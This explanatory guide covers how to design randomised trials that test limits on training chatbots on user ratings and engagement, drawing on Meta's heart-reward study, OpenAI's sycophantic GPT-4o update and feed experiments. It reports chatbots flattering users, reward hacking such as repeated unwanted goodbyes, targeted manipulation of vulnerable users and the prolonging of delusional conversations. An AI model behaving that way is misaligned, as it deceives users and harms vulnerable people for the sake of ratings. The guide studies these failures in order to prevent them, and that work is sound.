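# How to test whether limits on optimising AI systems for user approval and engagement protect users

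## What is being restricted, and why short-term metrics can mislead

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Developers train the model further so that people find its replies useful, and they judge usefulness partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, time spent and return visits. User-facing optimisation means training or selecting a system on such signals. It can improve a product, but it can also reward a system for flattering people, making itself hard to give up or changing what they want, because these can also bring good ratings and repeat visits. Some researchers and policymakers therefore propose restrictions, which are rules that limit how far developers may optimise on user signals. A test of a restriction compares people who use a restricted system with people who use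 an unrestricted one, to find out whether the restriction prevented a harm that ratings and visit counts do not reveal.

### Training on user signals and selecting on them

Reinforcement learning is the more direct form of user-facing optimisation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how trainers give the model a prompt, score its responses using a set of reward signals, and update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can cover correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

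Real users rate very few replies, so developers usually need a substitute for the missing ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one at Meta from "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team trained a second model on a million examples to predict the probability that a reply would get one, then used that prediction as a reward. They produced three versions of the same chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

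The other form is selection. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. If it then releases whichever version people rated higher or returned to more often, it has optimised for ratings and return visits, even if it used no user signals in training. A single test has little effect because it chooses among only a few candidates. But companies update their products often, and choosing each release by the same metric pushes the product in the same direction each time. OpenAI, for example, shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

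Companies can also train models on users' choices between side-by-side responses. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* describes a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization," in which ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and developers trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to the article, early versions that leaned heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the model more for some other reason, which could be better manners or flattery.

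There are good reasons to use such signals. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A restriction discards some of that information, so a fair test has to check for lost usefulness as well as prevented harm.

### Kinds of restriction

Five kinds of rule come up, and they intervene at different points.

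- Developers remove user ratings from the reward and train only on other signals, such as expert judgements and correctness. The aim is to stop the model from learning that agreement pays.
- Developers keep the ratings but cap their weight, so that pleasing the user can never outweigh being right. In the Meta experiment, a weight of 0.1 on hearts cost about 4% of the helpfulness score and a weight of 0.3 cost about 16%.
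- A separate veto model inspects candidate replies and rejects manipulative or flattering ones, however well users would rate them. In a weighted sum, high approval can buy off a serious fault; a veto is meant to prevent that trade. Han and colleagues suggest something close to it, which is to pursue hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.
- Developers shorten the reward horizon, so that a reply earns credit only for the current turn or session and never for later visits. A system that earns reward for next month's visits benefits in training from anything that brings the user back, including a change in what the user wants. The shorter horizon removes that payoff.
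- The company drops engagement as a launch criterion, so that more messages or more active days cannot decide which version it releases. This closes the selection route, which the other rules leave open.

The horizon rule is the contentious one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want training to take account of longer-term outcomes. They argue that approval at the end of a turn already rewards validation and smooth agreement, while the outcomes people care about in personal matters, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, arrive days or weeks later and provide no convenient training signal. They propose an opt-in mode that developers optimise for long-term well-being. A short horizon is meant to avoid rewarding later engagement, whereas Anderson and colleagues want to reward later well-being, so someone who could measure well-being reliably might accept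 both. Without that measurement, training over a longer horizon tends to reward whatever is easy to count, such as return visits.

OpenAI's public commitments face the same difficulty. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that rule requires a way to distinguish beneficial from non-beneficial time.

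### Two harms that look like success

Dependence means continuing to want or need a system out of proportion to the benefit it gives, or in a way that makes stopping hard. For example, a woman starts asking a chatbot to polish awkward messages to her landlord, and a year later she runs every text to her friends through it. The texts are no better than the ones she used to write, but she feels uneasy sending one unchecked.

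Preference manipulation is changing what a person wants by means that serve the system's objective and that the person would not endorse on reflection. For example, a man tells a companion app that he would like to join a choir. Whenever he mentions it, the app dwells on how tiring new people are and how pleasant his evenings with the app have been. After some weeks he no longer wants to go. If someone showed him the whole exchange and explained that the developer had trained the app to increase the time users spend on it, he would probably object.

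Both people look like excellent customers on a dashboard. The woman is active every day. The man stays longer and may well give the app a thumbs-up, because he rates it with the preferences it gave him. Checking one user signal against another does not help much. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. That correlation would appear whether users were satisfied or dependent.

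The harm may also fall on so few people that an average over all users would barely change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

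### How to read an experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know how a reward for hearts affects people. Comparing those who chose the new version with those who kept the old one would mislead, because keen users tend to switch first. Randomisation avoids this problem by having a computer assign each person to a group, or arm, by chance. With enough people, the arms then resemble each other in age, mood, habits and other traits, including those nobody measured. The treatment arm receives the new version, and the control arm, or control group, receives the version used for comparison. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome that the new version causes, and its simplest estimate is the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm.

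In Meta's test, users in the control arm gave about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. Users gave 1,097 (9.7% more) in the middle arm and about 1,280 (28% more) in the arm with the heaviest weight on hearts.

Even two identical chatbots would get slightly different results by chance. A 95% confidence interval allows for this by giving a range around the estimate; intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The interval here is the estimated difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. It runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million prompts for the heavily weighted version, and from 7 to 187 for the middle version, which only just excludes zero.

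Han and colleagues assigned users to arms but calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave dozens of hearts. Accounting for this would normally widen the intervals, and widening the middle version's interval by only a tenth would make it include zero.

Hearts can be counted directly, but loneliness and reliance are measured with questionnaire scores, and a two-point difference means little without knowing how much people's scores normally vary. Researchers therefore divide the difference between arms by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of that variation. If loneliness scores have an SD of 10 points, a two-point difference is an effect of 0.2 SD. Averages can hide harm concentrated in a small group. If a change worsens the scores of 2% of users by a full SD and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the average moves by only 0.02 SD.

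These terms don't settle what experimenters should measure, and Meta's result shows why that choice matters. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the heavily weighted version of the model, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without having the quality the score is meant to measure. The tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The 28% figure is a sound estimate of the effect on hearts, but it includes hearts given for the goodbyes.

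The episode also shows that different user signals can reward opposite behaviour. Rewarding hearts taught the model to end conversations, while rewarding time spent would favour prolonging them. Restricting the use of one signal may therefore do nothing to limit the other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind involved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI was preparing in spring 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal built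 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The A/B test and the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred responses from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

People who tried the model by hand were less happy. Model Behavior, the team that looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how plain the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers'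 impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users immediately complained. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later listed more serious effects: the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced. However, chief executive Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries include the March version among those updates.

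OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer post-mortem said that the offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and that no launch evaluation tracked it. Research on emotional reliance was under way but had not reached the launch process. The post-mortem also said that the A/B tests, which tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, lacked the right signals. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

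The A/B test probably measured users' preference correctly, since users in the trial did prefer HH. But thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the evaluation. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattery would score well in the evaluation because of that flattery, and a larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result.

The new reward signal's contribution is less certain than retellings of the case suggest. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions a comparison between HH and a version that differed only in lacking the thumbs signal, which would settle the question.

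The flattery was also crude enough for users to notice within a weekend. Reliance that builds up over months would not cause such an outcry, and it might well keep the metrics high. Those metrics still matter to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 an internal memo had set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

### Long conversations in harmful cases

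Chat logs from people who came to harm give some idea of the conversations that a high engagement count can include. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the logs identify the model, it is mostly GPT-4o in ChatGPT. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had invented faster-than-light travel. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features and checked a sample by hand. They then estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each feature appeared, adjusting for how far through the conversation the message came.

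Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued for more than 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. A team that judged its product by the number of messages sent would have counted these conversations as successes.

The study is observational, so it cannot establish that romantic messages lengthened conversations. Users who were already infatuated may have both written romantic messages and stayed for hours, and adjusting for position in the conversation does not rule this out. The sample is also highly selected. Participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, many came through a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. One person supplied 31% of all the messages. Without a comparison group of ordinary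 users, we cannot tell from the study how common such conversations are, or whether romantic talk goes with longer chats among people who come to no harm. Moore and colleagues call for research that can establish cause. Testing a restriction this way would mean randomly assigning people to chatbots with or without it and tracking outcomes other than how long they talk.

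## Building the restricted and unrestricted versions to compare

Experimenters have to build both chatbots for the test, because products already on the market rarely differ only in the restriction. If a company compared this year's restricted model with last year's unrestricted one, a difference between their users could come from newer training data, a larger model or a better memory feature. Random assignment wouldn't rule out these explanations, because it only determines who gets which chatbot.

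### One starting model, one difference

Both arms should start from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The developer should save it before any training on user signals, because a model that has already learned to flatter may keep flattering after the ratings are removed. The developer then trains two versions with the same data, computing power and rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. One version also gets the full user signal, while the other gets only as much of it as the restriction allows. Both run with the same system prompt, memory features and interface. Neither should be trained on the other's conversations during the trial, because that would blur the difference between them.

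Meta's experiment with heart reactions came close to this design. Han and colleagues started all three versions from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and changed only the weight on predicted hearts. They attribute the lower helpfulness scores to limited training effort being spent on hearts. Comparing the versions therefore measures the effect of optimising for hearts combined with the effect of weaker training on everything else.

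Restricting optimisation for user approval and engagement frees up training effort, and the experimenters must decide how to use it. A regulator will probably want the developer to use that effort as it would under a real rule, for example on harder training for correctness. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of user ratings alone would leave the rest of the training unchanged. The two trials could give different results, so the plan has to specify which one it describes.

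Training also introduces chance, because two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. With one model per arm, even a test with a million users would give a precise comparison of those two models only. To test the rule itself, the developer should train several models per arm and spread users across them. Each of Meta's reinforcement-learning runs used 256 H100 processors for one or two days. At an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour, an extra model would cost about $15,000 to $31,000.

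Some restrictions govern how a company chooses which version to launch. For these, each arm is a series of releases, and the developer should choose both series from the same pool of candidates, using engagement as the criterion in the unrestricted arm but not in the restricted one. If the two rules nearly always lead to the same choice, the restriction has almost no effect on the product, and the developer can find that out before recruiting participants.

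### A frozen arm and a graded dose

If people in the two arms end up equally dependent on their chatbots, training on user signals may have done no harm, or it may have done harm that the restriction was too weak to prevent. A third arm can separate these explanations. It uses a frozen model that has had no user-signal training and receives no updates during the trial. The difference between the unrestricted and frozen arms measures how much harm the optimisation causes, and the difference between the restricted and frozen arms measures how much of that harm remains under the restriction.

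In a long trial, if the other arms receive updates, the frozen model falls behind on recent events and new features, and some people will use it less for that reason alone. Experimenters can avoid this by freezing all three models, but then they learn nothing about harm that accumulates over successive updates.

A graded dose means testing several versions of the system, each with a different weight on the user signal. An on/off comparison can show that the signal matters, but deciding where to cap its weight requires results at several weights. In Meta's test, a weight of 0.1 produced about a third of the rise in hearts that a weight of 0.3 did, and about a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. But it produced about 60% of the rise in unwanted farewells: at 0.1, the chatbot put "bye" in 2.0% of its replies. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version without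 hearts, and both lost a similar amount on the safety score.

A cap at 0.1 would therefore have protected helpfulness fairly well but hardly protected safety. Meta could not have seen this if it had tested only zero and the highest weight. However, each extra arm takes participants from the others, which makes every comparison less precise. Researchers can also vary the dose without retraining by using a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that they add at different strengths to change its behaviour.

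### Writing down the quantity to estimate

Before the trial starts, the experimenters should write down their estimand, the exact quantity they intend to estimate. For a test of dependence it could be

τ = E[Yᵢ(restricted, 6 months) − Yᵢ(unrestricted, 6 months)]

where

- i is one person in the population of interest, such as adults who have just opened an account;
- Y is the outcome, here a dependence score on which higher is worse;
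- Yᵢ(restricted, 6 months) is the score that person would have six months after assignment to the restricted version;
- Yᵢ(unrestricted, 6 months) is the score the same person would have at the same time after assignment to the unrestricted version;
- E is the average over everyone in the population, and τ (tau) is the resulting effect. A negative τ means that the restriction reduced dependence.

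Nobody can experience both versions, so the experimenters see only one of each person's two scores and estimate τ from the difference between the arms' average scores.

The formula covers everyone the computer assigned, including people who stopped using the chatbot after a week. Leaving them out would spoil the comparison because, if the unrestricted version upset some people so much that they quit, the remaining users would look healthier than the original group. Experimenters therefore need to survey people who quit too. They also need to ask everyone about other chatbots, since people in the restricted arm can find flattery elsewhere.

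### Checking the difference and hiding it from users

A restriction can have no effect on what the chatbot writes. A veto model may reject only one reply in ten thousand, or other rewards may produce the same flattery that the ratings did. Before the trial, the developer should run every arm on the same prompts. Graders who don't know which arm wrote which reply should then score the replies for sycophancy, attempts to prolong the conversation and discouragement of other relationships. The developer should decide in advance how large a difference between arms would justify the trial, and repeat the check on real conversations during the trial.

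Meta did part of this check on its heart-trained models, confirming the change in tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading sample replies. Average reply length changed by only 1% or 2%, so longer replies can't explain the extra hearts.

Experimenters must also check whether people used the version assigned to them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to keep a particular feed setting on the social network X for about seven weeks. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded the setting, 89% complied. In the full sample, 85% reported complying always or most of the time. A chatbot developer can enforce the assignment on its servers, so the main remaining problem is that participants may use rival products.

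Blinding means keeping people from knowing which arm they are in. Someone who knows their chatbot is the "safe" one may report feeling less dependent on it because that seems the expected answer. Participants in the X experiment knew their setting because they had to choose it themselves. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an experiment on the social network Bluesky, shows how to avoid this. Its published instructions told participants their feed might or might not seem different from their previous one and asked them to use Bluesky normally.

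Blinding is harder when the chatbot's personality changes. ChatGPT users noticed within days when it became more flattering in April 2025. New users are easier to blind because they have no earlier version to compare it with. At the end of the experiment, the experimenters can ask participants to guess which version they used. If the guesses are much better than chance, self-reported outcomes are less trustworthy than measures of behaviour, such as whether people can do a task without the chatbot.

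### Has the restriction made the system less useful?

A dull enough chatbot would cause very little dependence, so the trial needs to show that the restricted version is still about as useful as the unrestricted one. Failing to find a difference in usefulness doesn't show this, because a small trial will miss almost any difference.

A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the restriction does not reduce usefulness too much. The experimenters choose a margin, the largest loss of usefulness they would accept. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the restricted version's usefulness minus the unrestricted version's. The restriction passes only if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin, because the data then rule out an unacceptable loss.

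Time spent is a bad measure of usefulness here, because a restriction on engagement may reduce time spent by design. In randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform when their timeline was ranked by engagement than when it was chronological. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) warns that such automatic behaviour may differ from what people say they value when they reflect. For a chatbot, a better measure is the share of set tasks that people complete correctly.

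In this invented example, a developer randomly assigns 9,000 new users to three equal arms and surveys all of them after six months. The dependence score runs from 0 to 100 and has a standard deviation of 20 points. Each user also attempts one practical task with the chatbot's help.

| Invented result at six months | Unrestricted | Restricted | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dependence score | 34.0 | 31.2 | 30.0 |
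| Users who completed the task correctly | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Average active days per week | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The restricted version scored 31.2 for dependence and the unrestricted version scored 34.0, so the estimate of τ is −2.8 points, or −0.14 SD, with a 95% interval from about −3.8 to −1.8. The unrestricted version scored 4.0 points above the frozen one, so the restriction prevented 70% of the added dependence. Active days fell by 8% under the restriction, and a company that looked only at that measure would have dropped the restriction.

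The developer had set a margin of 3 percentage points for the task. The restricted arm did 1 point worse, with an interval from −3.3 to +1.3. The interval includes zero, so the difference would not be significant in an ordinary test. It also includes losses greater than 3 points, so the restriction fails the non-inferiority test. With twice as many users and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2.6 to +0.6 and the restriction would pass.

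The margin matters just as much with real data. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people in five treatment arms, while a control group kept the default ranking. The experiment ran for six months with 9,386 participants. Averaged over the five arms, an index of users' experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD. The reported significance level (p < 0.01) implies that the confidence interval went no lower than about −0.07, so these changes would pass with a margin of 0.1 SD. The arm that added news stories might well fail, because its index fell by 0.068 SD and the reported significance level is consistent with a loss of up to 0.12 SD.

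### CharacterFlywheel

To build the unrestricted version, experimenters need a realistic picture of what a company does to raise engagement. Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the company developed models for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team produced 15 versions of the models, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

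In each round, trained annotators compared pairs of replies and judged which was more engaging. The team trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to train the next chatbot. It also built models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team then tested the new version against the current one for seven days, usually with about 10% of traffic in each arm.

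The team reported two engagement metrics. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a person used the product, averaged over everyone in the arm. Depth is the average engagement among people who used it at all. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on their predecessors. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%.

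Depth can mislead because the new version can change who counts as a user. If 100 people in the control arm send 20 messages each, depth is 20. If the new version keeps those 100 people sending as many messages and also attracts 100 who send two each, depth falls to 11, although nobody has chatted less. Depth would rise if a version drove away light users, even if nobody chatted more. Breadth avoids this problem because it includes everyone.

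Version 12 was the failure, with breadth barely changing and depth falling by 2.9%. In 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's, but on internal test conversations the figure was only 43.7%. The chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model without becoming more engaging to people, and it used a lot of emojis. The team then aimed to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

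Nie and colleagues also decided against using the predictions of user behaviour directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so the prediction rewarded flattery and good wishes. Han and colleagues had found the same problem with hearts. Nie and colleagues kept two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, to help choose training examples.

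Meta had largely adopted one of the proposed restrictions, keeping user ratings out of the reinforcement-learning reward, and engagement still rose. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the company judged each release by how much people used it. A trial that removed only the thumbs-up signal from such a system would compare two versions optimised for nearly the same thing. The unrestricted version should include every way the company pursues engagement, and the restricted version should remove those the rule is meant to prevent.

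The weekly tests can't measure the programme's total effect on people, because each test compared a version only with the one before it and no group stayed on an early version. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates don't account for all the growth in engagement over the period. Some releases also added features. Version 9, for example, introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%. If every release had made people slightly more dependent, separate seven-day comparisons would probably have missed it.

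Meta built cleaner comparisons for engineering questions. In one, it trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on older prompts. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6%. The same method would work for testing a restriction. Neither this programme nor the heart experiment reported effects on users' well-being or dependence, so we can't tell from the increases in engagement whether the people who used the products more were better or worse off.

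### The 2020 chronological feed experiment

The best-known experiment on switching off engagement-based ranking took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers worked with Meta to assign consenting adults either to the usual algorithmic feed or to one that showed the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. The team recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

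People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They spent some of that time on other platforms instead, and Iyer reports 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

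The researchers offered several possible explanations for why attitudes did not shift. Three months may have been too short. Participants' friends also still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends shared and so what participants saw.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later challenged the control arm in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed around the election, partly to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, and the original article had not reported them. In a separate Meta dataset, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argued that readers of the original article could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

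Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system in the control arm might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a control arm that changed partway through.

The criticism limits what we can conclude from the experiment, but the comparison is still randomised. Both groups were studied over the same weeks, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect of replacing the feed that Meta ran that autumn. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in that feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut this share by 24% throughout, a rough calculation suggests it would still have been about 22% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one, around half the measured difference. This estimate is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content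 differently and the dates don't match exactly.

An AI company could cause the same problem by softening its unrestricted chatbot during a trial, either to look good or in response to a scandal. Keeping copies of every arm's model and system prompt, and logging every change, guards against this. It is safer still for outside researchers to control the versions themselves. In the Bluesky experiment, as Northwestern University (2026) reports, William Brady's team built its own feeds, including the engagement-based one, so no platform could alter the comparison.

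### Why removal differs from restriction

A chronological feed removes the whole ranking system, including the part that optimises for engagement and the parts that demote unreliable sources and find posts a person cares about. It replaces them with a rule that favours whoever posted most recently. Some of these changes could help users and others could harm them, so a null result may mean that the effects cancelled out. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to remove all the training that makes it helpful in order to test a cap on the weight given to thumbs-ups.

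Stray and colleagues kept the platforms' ranking and adjusted it. Their changes reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD on average. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X, so altering a feed needn't reduce its use. The 2020 experiment could reliably detect effects on affective polarisation only from about 0.03 SD upwards, so it could easily have missed one as small as Stray and colleagues found. The two studies therefore don't show that adjusting the ranking works where removing it fails.

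Removal also fails to reverse some effects. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, but switching it off for existing users of the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, though some of it may reflect differences between the two groups, since people had chosen their original feeds.

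Chatbot users could carry effects over in the same way, through habits, saved memories and preferences that the earlier version helped form. A trial that moves existing users to a restricted chatbot estimates how much harm the rule can reverse. To estimate how much harm the rule can prevent, experimenters need people who have not used the unrestricted version.

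## When the system keeps learning during the experiment

An A/B test is simplest when each arm's chatbot stays the same throughout, but many chatbots change because developers keep training them on user interactions. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model this way and produces a new version every five hours. At that pace, a six-week trial would cover about 200 versions. If both arms contribute to the same training, one person's assignment can change the replies another person gets. Statisticians call this interference, and the usual comparison between arms assumes there is none.

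### How shared training hides an effect

In this invented example, a company retrains one chatbot every week on conversations from all its users. In the unrestricted arm, the chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one the user seems most likely to rate highly. In the restricted arm, it sends the first draft. Users tend to rate flattering replies highly, so conversations from the unrestricted arm contain more flattery. Retraining on those conversations makes later drafts more flattering in both arms.

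Suppose 10% of replies would be flattering anyway, choosing among drafts adds 4 percentage points, and retraining adds 16 points multiplied by the share of the training data from unrestricted users.

| Invented example: flattering replies | Unrestricted users | Restricted users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone unrestricted | 30% | – |
| Everyone restricted | – | 10% |
| Trial with half the users restricted | 22% | 18% |
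| Trial with 1% of users restricted | 29.8% | 25.8% |

Applying the rule to everyone would cut flattery by 20 points, but either trial shows a cut of only 4 points. This is because the restricted arm's chatbot has also learned from conversations in the unrestricted arm.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. They looked for it in a test on a large recommender system, where each country received either the usual algorithm or one that boosted recently published content. Among countries with the usual algorithm, people engaged more with recent content if their tastes overlapped more with those of the boosted countries. Among the boosted countries, overlap made almost no difference. The test did not randomise overlap, so other differences between the countries could explain the pattern,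 but leakage through the training data is the obvious explanation.

Shared data can even make the worse system look better in an A/B test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* for simple algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so a few unlucky results can make it abandon the best option for good. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of users. If an algorithm occasionally tries options at random, its losses can grow only with the logarithm of that number. When the two share data, the greedy algorithm's losses stop growing because it learns from the other's experiments without taking the losses they involve, so the A/B test favours it.

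In *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, Jeunen (2023) simulated five such methods and found a similar reversal. One method, which sometimes chose at random, ranked last when all five shared data but second when each learned only from its own data.

A test of a restriction could go wrong in this way if the restricted chatbot tried a wider range of replies and the unrestricted one learned from the results. Li and colleagues suggest that companies track the average result across both arms as they give the apparent winner to more users. If that average gets worse, the test has probably picked the wrong version.

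### Giving each arm its own training data

In a data-diverted design, each arm's model learns only from that arm's users. In the invented example, this would recover the full 20 points if both models still had enough data. But separate training makes the results noisier, as *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) showed by simulating a video platform.

Each simulated test compared two ranking formulas on 1.28 million users. Si ran 100 tests with each of four training methods, then repeated them with the same formula in both arms, so that any significant difference was a false alarm. These are the results for one outcome, the share of short videos among those recommended:

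| Training during the test | Average error (points) | Actual spread of results (SD, points) | Spread implied by the usual formula (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models learn from all data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Each model learns from its own arm | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Both models frozen | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Both learn from all data, with weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 45% |

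Keeping the data separate removed most of the average error, but the results of single tests varied about 15 times as much as the usual standard error implied. The usual formula, which accounts for chance differences between users, doesn't account for the chance differences that build up between two models as they learn from different people. The solution is again to train several models per arm, each on its own random group of users, and to calculate the standard error from the variation between models, but this divides the data still further.

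Models trained on less data tend to be worse, and Brennan and colleagues warn that this may affect one arm more than the other, especially if the arms differ in size. When Si cut the treatment arm from half the users to a fifth, the average error with separate data grew from 0.3 to 1.9 points. A company can keep the arms equal in size by putting everyone else in a third group, which gets the ordinary product and is left out of the comparison. User ratings are particularly scarce. At Meta AI's rate of about one heart per thousand messages, an arm with a million messages a day would supply only about 1,000 hearts.

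Si's own proposal, the last row of the table, trains both models on all the data but gives more weight to items typical of each model's own arm. If the arms are the same size, an item that a classifier gives an 80% chance of coming from the restricted arm gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in training the restricted model and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in training the other. This nearly eliminated the average error, but its false-alarm rate was 45%, so it too needs a better way of calculating uncertainty.

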